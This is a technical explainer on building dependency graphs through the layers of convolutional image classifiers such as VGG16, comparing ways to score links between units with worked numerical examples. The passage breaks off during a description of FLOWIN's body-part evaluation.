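# Layer-to-layer dependency graphs for deep convolutional networks

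## What is a layer-to-layer dependency graph?

A layer-to-layer dependency graph is a partial map of a deep convolutional network, a kind of neural network that recognises what an image shows by passing it through many layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit responds to some visual pattern. The graph keeps only the units that matter for a particular outcome, such as the label "bird" for one photograph, and links each of them to the units in the next layer that depend on it. Researchers build these graphs to find out which simple patterns the network combines into complex ones, and whether it bases the label on the bird or on the branch under it.

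### From a photograph to a class score

*Feature-flow Interpretation of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cui, Wang and Wang, 2020) traces the prediction "bird" for a single photograph through VGG16, a network introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). Newer networks overtook VGG16 long ago, but its layers form a simple chain, without the skip connections that carry activations past intermediate layers in many later designs. The photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. Thirteen convolutional layers follow, then three fully connected layers, in which every input value feeds every output.

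A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over its input. At each position, it multiplies every kernel weight by the input value underneath and adds up the products. Training sets the weights. VGG16's kernels are three by three. The input usually consists of several maps. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) explains that the layer produces each output map by convolving every input map with a separate kernel and adding the results position by position. Its example has two input maps and three output maps, so it uses six kernels.

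One output channel of such a layer is a unit, and the grid of values that it outputs for a given image is its feature map. Many papers say "neuron" or "filter" for the same thing. The values in the map are the unit's activations. Write Xᵢ for the feature map of unit i in the lower layer, Kᵢⱼ for the kernel that connects it to unit j in the layer above, ∗ for convolution and bⱼ for a constant called the bias. The feature map of unit j is then

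Yⱼ = ReLU(bⱼ + Σᵢ Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unit j responds to beaks. At the beak, a lower unit for pointed corners contributes 1.6, one for light-dark edges contributes 0.7, one for leaf texture contributes −0.4, and the others contribute nothing. Adding a bias of −0.5 gives an activation of 1.4. Over the branch, the sum might be −0.9, so ReLU would make the activation zero.

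VGG16 also has five pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Together they reduce each map from 224 by 224 to 7 by 7, while the number of units per layer rises from 64 to 512. A feature map near the end shows only roughly where something is in the photograph, but each value in the map depends on a large part of the photograph.

The final layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The original VGG16 has 1,000 classes; in a version with a class "bird", a graph for this photograph has to account for the bird logit. A common tool for this is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes when an activation changes slightly. If the gradient for some activation is 0.3, raising that activation by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.03. This rate holds only for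 small changes. Switching a unit off can change the logit by quite a different amount, because sums in later layers may cross zero, and ReLU replaces negative sums with zero.

### Too many links to read

A convolutional network is already a graph, which *VisualBackProp* (2016) defines formally with one vertex per neuron, one part per layer, and a weight on each edge that amplifies whatever flows along it. A pixel's contribution to the last layer is a sum over all the paths connecting them.

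A full dependency graph has too many edges and paths to read easily. Each unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, so two neighbouring layers of 512 units have 262,144 connected pairs. Each pair has its own three-by-three kernel, which brings the total to about 2.4 million weights. VGG16's convolutional layers together have 4,224 units and about 1.6 million pairs in neighbouring layers. The number of paths grows even faster, with about 134 million ways to pick one unit from each of the last three convolutional layers. Nothing stands out in a drawing of the whole graph, so anyone who wants a readable one has to decide which nodes to keep and how to weight the edges between them.

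Units are the obvious nodes, but some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, another image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it strongly show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle property common to all of them. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single edge between them represents 25 possible connections, which the graph does not distinguish. Some methods therefore define nodes as groups of units, patterns that correspond to object parts, or directions in a layer's activation space, which are weighted combinations of its units.

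There are more options for the edges, whose weights can come from the kernels, activations, gradients or an experiment on the network.

### CNNVis

CNNVis was an early system that made both choices for deep convolutional networks. Liu, Shi and colleagues designed it for machine-learning engineers and described it in *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). It draws the network as a directed acyclic graph, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Liu, Shi and colleagues credit Tzeng and a co-author with an earlier drawing of this kind, which became badly cluttered for large networks.

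CNNVis reduces the clutter by grouping layers and units. It divides the layers into groups at each pooling layer and shows a representative layer from each group. For every unit, it computes the average activation on the images of each class, so with ten classes each unit has a list of ten numbers. It then clusters units with similar lists, assuming that they have similar roles. Between two clusters, it averages the positive and negative weights separately, because a joint average could be near zero and hide strong connections of both signs. Finally, it bundles the strongest edges.

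The engineers tried CNNVis on networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. One engineer had a network whose training had got stuck, and the graph showed that nearly all its weights were negative. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, these weights produced negative sums in the next layer. ReLU turned those sums into zeros, and a unit that outputs only zeros stops learning. He added batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values before they reach ReLU, and the network then trained to an error rate of 9.43%, against 11.33% for the team's base network. This result is decent support for the diagnosis but weaker evidence for the tool, because the case studies had no comparison group and involved members of the expert team that had helped to shape CNNVis.

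The graph in CNNVis gives an overview of the network. Users can pick classes and fade out the units that respond weakly to them, but the graph does not isolate the route to one decision. Liu and colleagues concede that the CNNVis display of activations becomes hard to read beyond about a hundred classes. The nodes in a layer-by-layer diagram need not be units. In *Deep Dive into Deep Neural Networks with Flows*, Halnaut, Giot and colleagues drew a diagram whose nodes are clusters of images that a layer processes alike, and whose edges are the images that two clusters share. Such a diagram shows at which layer the classes separate, but not which units depend on which.

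### What an edge can mean

CNNVis took its edges from the trained weights. Other graphs take theirs from correlations or experiments, which changes what an edge means. Neuroscientists have had to make the same distinctions for the brain. *Revealing directed effective connectivity of cortical neuronal networks from measurements* (2022) separates structural connectivity (physical links), functional connectivity (statistical dependence between activities) and effective connectivity (the causal influence of one element on another). It also explains why a physical link may go unused and why a statistical dependence may be indirect.

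In a convolutional network, weights connect every pair of units in neighbouring layers, so only the size of the weights can be informative. Even a large weight has no effect on a given image if the lower unit's feature map is zero everywhere. *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) therefore separates the static graph, in which the weights define where information could flow, from the graph of the flow that an actual input produces.

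A different kind of graph links units whose activations are correlated. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2024), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, took their procedure directly from brain research. They record each unit's activation over many inputs and weight the edge between every two units by the absolute value of their correlation. Nearly every unit is therefore linked to every other, and the graph for VGG16's convolutional units would have almost nine million edges. Analysts usually delete the edges below some threshold, but Songdechakraiwut and Wu point out that a different threshold can give a substantially different graph. They use a method that doesn't require a fixed threshold.

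Correlation also joins units that have no effect on each other. A beak unit and an eye unit in the same layer have no weights connecting them, yet both are active on most photographs of birds because birds have beaks and eyes. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) note in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* that a functional connection can be reported without any claim about how it arose. The bird graph of Cui and colleagues is closer to a functional graph than it may look. Below the last convolutional layer, they search for a few lower feature maps whose weighted sum reproduces the pattern of activations above. The fit uses the maps but not the kernels, so an edge shows that patterns match in this image but does not show that one produced the other.

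The standard way to test whether changing one unit changes another is ablation. Researchers remove a unit's or a link's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, then run the same image again and compare the results. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) uses ablation to build a "dependency graph" whose nodes are groups of units. The researchers ablated pairs of important groups in different layers. If one group no longer mattered once the other was removed, they inferred that information passed between them and drew an edge. This inference is reasonable but can be wrong. If a third group in a higher layer depends on both, removing either makes the other useless, even when no information passes between them.

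Ablation can test a whole subgraph as well as a single edge. Olah and colleagues called a set of features and the weighted edges between them a circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that several variants of the definition have followed, but the term usually means a subgraph that researchers believe computes a particular feature, concept or behaviour. A necessity test ablates the circuit and measures how much the behaviour degrades. A sufficiency test keeps only the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour remains. The two tests can disagree when, for example, a network has two separate routes from the photograph to the label "bird". Either route alone may be sufficient, in which case neither is necessary. A sufficiency test is also easy to pass with a large enough circuit, since the complete network always passes. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026),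 which studies newer networks than VGG16, therefore measures both how small a circuit is and how well it preserves the behaviour.

### One image, a class or a concept

A graph for one photograph may include units that matter only because of that photograph's angle or background. In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) objected that explanations of single images make it hard to see what is typical of a class, because users have to compare many of them by hand. Their system builds one graph per class. It counts how often each unit is among the most active across all images of the class, and how often each lower unit is among its strongest influences, then keeps the units that score highest in the resulting network. For the class "tench", a freshwater fish, the graph contained a unit for hands holding a fish, with units for scales, people and fish feeding into it. This suggested that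 InceptionV1 relied partly on the angler to recognize tench. The model classified tench accurately, so accuracy alone would not have raised this suspicion, and confirming it takes an ablation.

A concept is a visual property that people can recognise, such as a colour, a texture, an object part or an object. To build a graph for one, researchers collect a set of images that share it, which Anani and colleagues call a concept dataset, and look for the units and links that carry it. For "beak", the images might show ducks, parrots and eagles. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) is a recent attempt to build fine-grained concept graphs. Concept graphs overlap with class graphs, since a set of images from one class can also serve as a concept dataset, but a concept graph need not end at a logit and can end instead at whatever units respond to the concept.

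Graphs also differ in where construction starts. Cui and colleagues start with the bird prediction and select the units in the last convolutional layer that matter for it. They then look for the units below that account for those, and continue towards the pixels. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes ACDC, an automated method for language models. ACDC also goes through the edges backward from the output, and it deletes those that make little difference. Working backward keeps the graph tied to the outcome, but a wrong choice near the output affects every layer below it.

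Working forward means starting from an early unit and following what depends on it. Olah and colleagues started from curve-detecting units in InceptionV1 and worked back to simpler curve and line detectors and forward to units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. A forward graph may well lead to units that don't affect the bird logit. That is fine for someone who wants to know what the network does with a curve, but most of the graph is irrelevant to explaining why this photograph got the label "bird".

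## How is the strength of a link between two units measured?

Researchers have at least five common ways to put a number on an edge, and for the same image they can rank the lower units in opposite orders. A unit with three inputs is enough to show why. Call its activation b and the activations of the lower units a₁, a₂ and a₃:

b = ReLU(2a₁ + a₂ − 3a₃ − 1)

The weights are 2, 1 and −3, and the bias is −1. Suppose one photograph gives a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 3 and a₃ = 0. The sum inside the brackets is 0.2 + 3 − 0 − 1 = 2.2. It is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and b = 2.2. In a convolutional layer, each activation is a whole feature map and each weight is a kernel, but this example considers only a single position.

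### Weight size

The simplest measure is the absolute value of the weight, |wᵢ|. It is 2 for a₁, 1 for a₂ and 3 for a₃, so a₃ ranks first and a₂ last. But a₃ is zero on this photograph and adds nothing to b, while nearly all of b comes from a₂. The measure does not include the activations, the bias or ReLU.

The weights between units can still reveal how a unit works. Olah and colleagues read a car circuit in InceptionV1 directly from the weights, starting with a car-detecting unit in layer mixed4c and looking for the units that feed it. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the three units with the largest weights in the layer below respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. Each link is a small grid of weights. A positive weight means that the lower unit excites the upper one when it is active at that position, and a negative weight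 means that the lower unit inhibits the upper one. From the layout of the weights, Olah and colleagues found that the car unit responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Someone who has read a circuit this way can test the reading by predicting what will happen if the weights change.

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) usually looked at the largest weights and left out a long tail of small ones, without knowing how much of the computation the tail contains. Many links in InceptionV1 run through a narrow intermediate layer, so to get one grid per link, they multiplied the weights on both sides of that layer and ignored the ReLU in between.

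Multiplying the weights between layers can hide a real dependence. One InceptionV1 unit detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. It gets its input from detectors for each of the two arrangements. A unit for fine texture two layers down can excite or inhibit these detectors, depending on where the texture is. The two effects cancel when the weights are multiplied, so the fine-texture unit seems to have no influence on the boundary unit. Voss and colleagues suggest taking the gradient for a particular image instead.

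Even a measure that used all the weights would give a link the same strength for every photograph, including one in which tall grass hides a car's wheels and the network has to recognise the car by its windows. Rajaram and colleagues have some evidence that this matters in practice. When they cut the paths through units chosen by weight size in a fine-tuned InceptionV1, accuracy barely changed, and cutting paths through randomly chosen units had just as little effect.

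### Activation times gradient

The next measure multiplies the lower unit's activation by the gradient of the upper unit:

scoreᵢ = aᵢ · ∂b/∂aᵢ

While b is active, its gradient with respect to each input is the weight on that input. The scores are therefore 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, 3 × 1 = 3 and 0 × (−3) = 0, which reverses the ranking by weight size. They add up to 3.2, while b is 2.2, because the scores leave out b's bias of −1.

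The score of 3 for a₂ is larger than b itself because the gradient gives a linear approximation of b, in which lowering a₂ by 3 would lower b by 3. But b cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero when a₂ is still 0.8.

Graph builders use several variants. Rajaram and colleagues multiply the absolute activation by the gradient of the upper feature map's size (the square root of the sum of its squared values). *EXP-CAM* (2025) combines the kernel with a measure of how active the lower unit is. In the example, weight times activation gives the same values as activation times gradient (0.2, 3 and 0), and the two measures differ only when b is inactive.

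For example, if a₃ changes from 0 to 1, the sum becomes 0.2 + 3 − 3 − 1 = −0.8 and b drops to zero. Small changes in the inputs now have no effect on b, so every gradient and every score is zero. Weight times activation still gives 0.2, 3 and −3, which correctly identifies a₃ as the unit that holds b down. But these values would be the same if the bias were −100 and b could not become active, because the calculation leaves out both the bias and ReLU.

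### Zeroing the lower unit

For a single link, ablation gives the drop in b when the lower activation becomes zero:

dropᵢ = b − b(with aᵢ = 0)

Zeroing a₁ lowers b from 2.2 to 2, a drop of 0.2. Zeroing a₂ makes the sum −0.8, so b falls to zero, a drop of 2.2. Zeroing a₃ changes nothing because it was already zero. The gradient score of 3 for a₂ therefore overstated its effect by more than a third.

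The drops add up to 2.4, slightly more than b, because each one is measured with the other inputs in place and the inputs interact. Zeroing a₂ alone brings b to zero, so zeroing a₁ as well causes no further drop. With redundant units, the drops can instead add up to too little, because zeroing either unit alone may cause no drop.

Ablation can also measure a link into a silent unit. In the version with a₃ = 1, zeroing a₃ raises b from 0 to 2.2, so the measured drop is −2.2. Olah and colleagues describe this kind of inhibition in InceptionV1, where two series of units, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right, inhibit each other over several layers. On a photograph of a dog facing left, this inhibition may silence a unit for right-facing heads. The silent unit's gradient is then zero, so a graph based on gradients has no edge for the link that silenced it.

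*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a prediction among a network's inputs, lists the average value and samples from the training data as alternatives to zero for the replacement value. If a₂ averages 2 over many photographs and a₃ averages 0.5, replacing a₂ with its average lowers b to 1.2, a drop of 1, and replacing a₃ with its average lowers b to 0.7, a drop of 1.5. By this measure a₃ matters more than a₂, because a₃ is unusually inactive on this photograph, which allows b to be active. Both results are correct. Zeroing measures what the active units add to b, while replacing with the average measures the effect on b of each unit's difference from its average.

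Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the network only to the extent that the methods share such choices. Disagreement is common. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The comparison was of input features, but the same formulas apply to links between units.

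Ablation can also put the network into a state that never occurred in training. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raised this concern about altered images in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A score may drop simply because the network was not trained on anything like the altered image. A layer with one feature map missing is probably less unusual than an image with a grey square in it, but removing the map isn't necessarily harmless.

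### How well the gradient predicts the drop

Activation times gradient gives a quick estimate of the drop from zeroing, and would equal the drop if b changed linearly with the activation. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) tested this kind of estimate on small language models. They replaced the activation carried by one link with its value from a different, "corrupted" prompt, and measured the change in the model's output. They compared this change with the gradient times the difference between the two activations.

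The estimates matched the measured effects fairly weakly, with an R² of 0.27, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Judging by the fitted line, they were also about twice as large as the real effects. For the outliers examined, the true curve bent away from the straight line, much as b does when a₂ falls below 0.8.

Even so, the estimates were good enough to select links. In two of three tasks, they recovered the circuits researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did, the ablation-based method that deletes edges one at a time. A rough estimate can rank the important links near the top even if it gets their strength wrong. The result comes from language models whose nodes are attention heads and small subnetworks, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard. Their advice to use the gradient first and then ablate what remains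 is sensible for convolutional networks too.

The estimate also depends on which output is tracked. ACDC usually tracks the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the intact network. In the intact network this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and the estimate is zero for every link. Syed and colleagues avoided this by tracking differences between logits.

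### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to take account of bends like the one in b. Instead of using the gradient only at the actual activations, the method averages it along a straight line from a baseline, such as zero, to the actual values. With a baseline of zero, the score of a link is

IGᵢ = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂b/∂aᵢ (αa₁, αa₂, αa₃) dα

As α rises from 0 to 1, all three activations grow together from zero to their full values. In the example, the sum inside b is 3.2α − 1, which is negative until α reaches 0.3125. Each activation's gradient is zero up to that point and equals its weight afterwards, so the average gradient is 0.6875 times the weight. The scores are 0.1 × 2 × 0.6875 = 0.1375 for a₁, 3 × 1 × 0.6875 = 2.0625 for a₂ and 0 for a₃.

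These add up to 2.2, which equals b. The scores always sum to the change in the output between the baseline and the input, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. Here the bias has reduced the scores of a₁ and a₂ in proportion.

Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic, which is approximate because a program samples the gradient at a limited number of points. With ten points in the example, seven lie where b is active, so the scores are 0.14 and 2.1. Their sum, 2.24, is slightly off. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total.

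Integrated gradients was designed for pixels, and one of its main advantages appears only over several layers. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, activation times gradient gives x a score of 0 because the gradient at x = 2 is zero, whereas integrated gradients gives it a score of 1. A single ReLU unit has no such plateau while it is active, so the problem arises only when researchers measure a link's effect on something further up, such as a logit.

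Integrated gradients still fails for the silent unit. With a₃ = 1, the sum inside b is 0.2α − 1, which is negative for every α from 0 to 1, so every score is zero. The scores add up to b = 0, as they should.

Completeness also isn't enough to single out one correct division. Another method removes the inputs one after another, in every possible order, and averages the drop in output that each input causes. For a₁ and a₂ this gives 0.1 and 2.1, which also sum to 2.2. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the methods differ more sharply, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while the averaging method assigns half to each input. They call preferring one method over the other somewhat subjective. The averaging method is impractical for a layer of 512 units, which can be removed in 512 × 511 × 510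 × … orders.

### Relevance passed backward

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of a class and hands it down through the network. Each unit divides the relevance that it has received among the units below, in proportion to what they contributed. If Rⱼ is the relevance of upper unit j, the share that goes to lower unit i is

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

A lower unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the units above. The division loses no relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer.

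In the example the contributions are 0.2, 3 and 0, which add up to 3.2. If b has a relevance of 2.2, a₁ receives 0.2/3.2 of it, or 0.1375, and a₂ receives 3/3.2, or 2.0625. Integrated gradients gives the same numbers. The two methods agree for any single active ReLU unit whose bias is zero or negative, if the baseline is zero and the unit's relevance equals its activation. They generally differ in a network of many layers.

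The shares depend on how the rule treats the bias. Some versions add the bias to the denominator, which becomes 2.2. The shares are then 0.2 and 3, as for activation times gradient, and the remaining −1 goes to the bias. Sarpong and Commey note that in a ReLU network without biases, the simplest form of relevance propagation is identical to activation times gradient. Anyone who reports relevance scores therefore has to state which rule produced them.

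Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance can differ between two networks that compute the same function in different ways. This is a serious fault in a method meant to show which pixels matter, but it seems less serious for a dependency graph, which is meant to describe a particular network's internal structure.

Ordinary relevance propagation sums the relevance that reaches a unit by all routes from a class. Suppose that a₂ also feeds a second upper unit, c, which passes a relevance of 2 down to it. The total for a₂ is then 4.0625, which does not show how much came through b. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that separates the routes. Concept Relevance Propagation sends relevance down from the class to the layer of interest, sets it to zero for every unit in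 that layer except the chosen one, and continues from there. If b is the chosen unit, a₂ keeps only the 2.0625 that came through b. In a convolutional layer, the method computes a share for every pair of positions in the two feature maps and sums these shares to get one number per pair of units.

Their example uses a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, and a VGG16 trained on 1,000 classes. They chose unit 102 in the last convolutional layer, which they labelled "animal on branch" after looking at the images for which it was most relevant. They then traced its relevance back through the two layers below, keeping the two strongest contributors at each step. Some of the lower units responded to horizontal wood and to brown, knobby surfaces, and others to colourful feathers and threads. The thickness of each edge in the drawing shows its share of the relevance.

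The graph plausibly explains how the unit combines a branch with plumage, but only for this photograph. Achtibat and colleagues point out that other paths could activate the same unit, such as one with fur instead of feathers. They chose the labels by interpreting sample images. The shares describe how the rule divided the score, and switching off the feather unit could lower unit 102's activation by more or less than its share.

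Relevance is a better measure than a unit's activation alone. Achtibat and colleagues examined a VGG16 unit that is most active for brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. For an image of an ambulance, one of those that activated it most strongly, the unit ranked only 27th in its layer by relevance, with 0.8% of the total. For an image of an alligator, it ranked second, with 5.1%. The network apparently used the unit's response to coarse patterns mainly to recognise reptile skin.

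But high relevance does not make a unit necessary. In another VGG16, the same researchers found units that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. When they set the 20 most relevant ones to zero, one after another, the network could still recognise the safe, even though the units had helped the prediction.

### What each measure costs

A forward pass runs an image through the network, and a backward pass computes gradients or relevance from the top down. The table shows the computation needed to score all the links from a layer of 512 units into one unit above, next to the scores from the example.

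| Measure | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 2 | 1 | 3 | none |
| Activation times gradient | 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Zeroing | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 513 forward |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1375 | 2.0625 | 0 | 20–300 forward and backward |
| Relevance | 0.1375 | 2.0625 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |

One forward pass with a lower unit zeroed gives the change in every unit of the next layer. Measuring all 262,144 links between two layers of 512 units therefore takes 513 forward passes, one for each lower unit and one with no unit zeroed. Activation times gradient needs a separate backward pass for each of the 512 upper units, so the two methods take roughly the same amount of computation for a complete pair of layers.

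A strong link into b matters little for the label "bird" if b hardly affects the bird logit. Measuring a single link's effect on the logit means cutting only that link and running the rest of the network. This takes one forward pass per link, or about 1.6 million passes per image for VGG16's convolutional layers. The gradient estimate of Syed and colleagues covers all the links with two forward passes and one backward pass, or one of each when the replacement value is zero. It multiplies the link's contribution to the receiving unit by the logit's gradient with respect to that unit. If the link from a₂ contributes 3 to b and the gradient at b is 0.1, the estimated effect is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

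*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies this estimate, with zero as the replacement, to a convolutional autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input image. It scores whole layers instead of units and keeps the three with by far the highest scores. Selecting the nodes first also saves effort. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) starts from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each example, which still leaves up to 500,000 possible edges.

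### Positions, images and signs

A link between two feature maps has many values, one for each pair of positions that the kernel connects, but a graph usually shows a single number. Summing the values discards their spatial layout. For example, Olah and colleagues found units that detect a head with a neck and respond to the head only on the correct side, which a summed weight cannot show. If a kernel had positive weights at the bottom and equally large negative weights at the top, they would sum to zero and the link would disappear from the graph.

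A sum also favours patterns that cover a large area. A response of 0.05 at 100 positions along a branch adds up to 5, more than a response of 3 at the beak, whereas the maximum favours the beak. Achtibat and colleagues ran into this problem when they picked sample images to represent units. For a VGG16 unit that the network uses mostly for sea scenes, the images with the highest single activation showed mainly the legs of long-haired dogs. For a bow-tie unit, the maximum worked well, but the images with the highest summed activation showed round orange shapes. The choice between sum and maximum affected relevance less than activation, but no single rule suits both units.

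Averaging over images can combine routes that never occur together on the same image. Suppose a second photograph gives a₁ = 2, a₂ = 0 and a₃ = 0, so that b = 3 and zeroing a₁ reduces b to 0. Averaged over the two photographs, the drops are 1.6 for a₁ and 1.1 for a₂. The graph then shows b depending substantially on both units, although on each photograph it depended almost entirely on one of them. Signed scores can also cancel if a lower unit excites b on some images and inhibits it on others. Syed and colleagues average absolute values to prevent this, but an absolute value does not show whether the link raised or lowered the output.

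The sign of a link can distinguish two classes. Achtibat and colleagues compared four VGG16 units that all respond to buttons or keys. For the class "remote control", two units for round buttons received positive relevance and one for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost exactly reversed. A graph without the negative links would omit the evidence against each class.

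Negative links make a graph harder to read, especially when the edges are percentages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* divides each edge by the total score of its target neuron, and the edges of the bee-eater graph are also shares. With a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 3, the shares are 6% and 94%. If a₃ rises to 0.5, the contributions become 0.2, 3 and −1.5, and the shares become 12%, 176% and −88%.

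## How can one decision be traced through a few units in each layer?

To explain one decision with a graph small enough to read, researchers need a rule for choosing units as well as a good measure of link strength. Some start at the prediction and rebuild each layer from a few units in the layer below. Others remove units as long as the prediction stays the same, then keep the rest.

Cui and colleagues took the first approach with their photograph of a bird, using a method called FLOWIN (feature-flow interpretation). A feature flow is the set of units and links selected through the layers for one decision. The journal version of the paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Multimedia* in 2020.

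### Finding the units behind the bird prediction

FLOWIN's starting point in the last convolutional layer comes from an earlier method by the same three researchers. Cui, Wang and Wang (2019), in *CHIP*, measured how much each unit matters for a class by switching units off at random. They placed a gate behind every unit in a layer. An open gate passes the feature map on unchanged, and a closed gate replaces it with zeros. In each trial, they picked a random number of gates to leave open, ran an image through the network, and recorded the class probabilities and each unit's average activation after its gate.

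They then fitted the probability of each class as a weighted sum of those averages:

p(bird) ≈ Σₖ wₖzₖ

Here zₖ is the average activation of unit k, which is zero if its gate is closed, and wₖ is the unit's importance for "bird". The fit penalizes the size of the weights, which pushes those of unhelpful units to zero. It gives more influence to images that the intact network confidently assigns to the class, and to trials with fewer closed gates. A trial with n closed gates counts in proportion to exp(−n/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the influence fades. For a VGG16 with 1,000 classes, Cui and colleagues used about 1.3 million training images and around a hundred million gated versions of the network.

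Adding up the feature maps with these weights gives a single map, which should be brightest where the network's evidence for the class is strongest. To check this, a box drawn around the bright region was compared with boxes drawn by people. The box or the class was wrong for 51.45% of images, against 56.47% for Grad-CAM, a common method that takes its weights from gradients. VGG16 misclassified 30.12% of the images, so neither method could have had a lower error rate than that.

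### Rebuilding each layer from the one below

Call the combined map y. FLOWIN looks for a few feature maps in a lower layer whose weighted sum resembles y. It shrinks the lower maps to the size of y and writes each of them as a column of numbers in a table D, with one column per unit. The list x holds one weight per unit, so Dx is the weighted sum of the lower maps. FLOWIN then minimises

(μ/2)‖y − z‖² + ½‖Dx − z‖² + λ‖x‖₀

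over x and z. The double bars with a small 2 stand for a sum of squares. The map z is a "denoised" version of y, which Cui and colleagues introduced because shrinking the lower maps adds noise. The first term keeps z close to y, and the second makes the weighted sum match z. In the third term, ‖x‖₀ is the number of weights that aren't zero, so every extra unit costs λ.

Finding the best x exactly would mean comparing sets of units, and there are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to pick just ten units out of 512. FLOWIN therefore replaces the count with ‖x‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values. This l1 penalty makes the problem convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. It also still produces zeros, because shrinking a weight by 0.01 lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the weight is large or small. A unit that barely improves the fit therefore ends up with a weight of zero.

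The algorithm starts with z = y and alternates between two steps. First it holds z fixed and finds the weights. This step has its own inner loop, which computes an ordinary least-squares fit, moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, and repeats until the two results agree. With a fixed amount of 0.2, for example, weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.6, 0.1 and 0. Then the algorithm holds the weights fixed and updates the denoised map:

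z = (Dx + μy)/(1 + μ)

This is an average of the rebuilt map and the original one. If y is 3 at some position, Dx is 2 and μ is 1, then z becomes 2.5.

The denoising term does less than its name suggests. Putting the formula for z back into the objective leaves

μ/(1 + μ) · ½‖Dx − y‖² + λ‖x‖₁

which is an ordinary sparse fit to the original map y. If the alternation runs until nothing changes, the only effect of z is to make the penalty stronger, by a factor of (1 + μ)/μ. With μ = 1, the penalty doubles. The same weights would come out of a fit without z and with a larger λ.

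FLOWIN then uses the weights to sum the selected lower maps into a combined map, which becomes the target for the next layer down. In VGG16, Cui and colleagues traced the flow through the five pooling layers. The step from the fifth pooling layer to the fourth spans three convolutional layers and their ReLUs, which FLOWIN approximates with one weighted sum.

In that step, a weighted sum of the 512 units in the fourth pooling layer has to match only the 49 positions (7 × 7) of the combined map in the fifth pooling layer. With far more weights than numbers to match, many different sets of units can fit equally well, and the penalty determines which set appears in the graph. An l1 fit to 49 numbers never needs more than 49 units, which is less than 10% of the layer, so some of the sparsity that Cui and colleagues measured in their flows comes from the size of the maps.

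FLOWIN also gives one weight per selected unit, whereas a full dependency graph would have one per pair of units. If it selects five units in one layer and eight in the layer below, the eight weights describe how to rebuild the combined map, but not which of the eight feeds which of the five. Fitting each upper unit's map separately would give weights for the individual pairs.

### The body-part test

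For the bird photograph, the flow in the fifth pooling layer included unit 331, which was active mainly on the bird's torso, and unit 260, which was active on its head. In the third pooling layer, the selected units responded to simpler features such as the bird's outline. Flows also varied with what was visible in different images of the same class. Unit 219, which responded to a neck seen from the side, was in the flow for three photographs of cocks but not for a fourth, which did not show the neck from that angle.

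Cui and colleagues tested the selection more systematically on PASCAL VOC Part, a set of photographs in which people have outlined animals' body parts. They drew 50 images at random from each of six classes: bird, cat, cow, dog, horse and sheep. For each image, they compared the units in the flow with an equal number of the most active units in the same layer. They measured how well a unit's active region matched a body part by intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. For each body part, they took the best overlap of any selected unit and added up these values over the 50 images.

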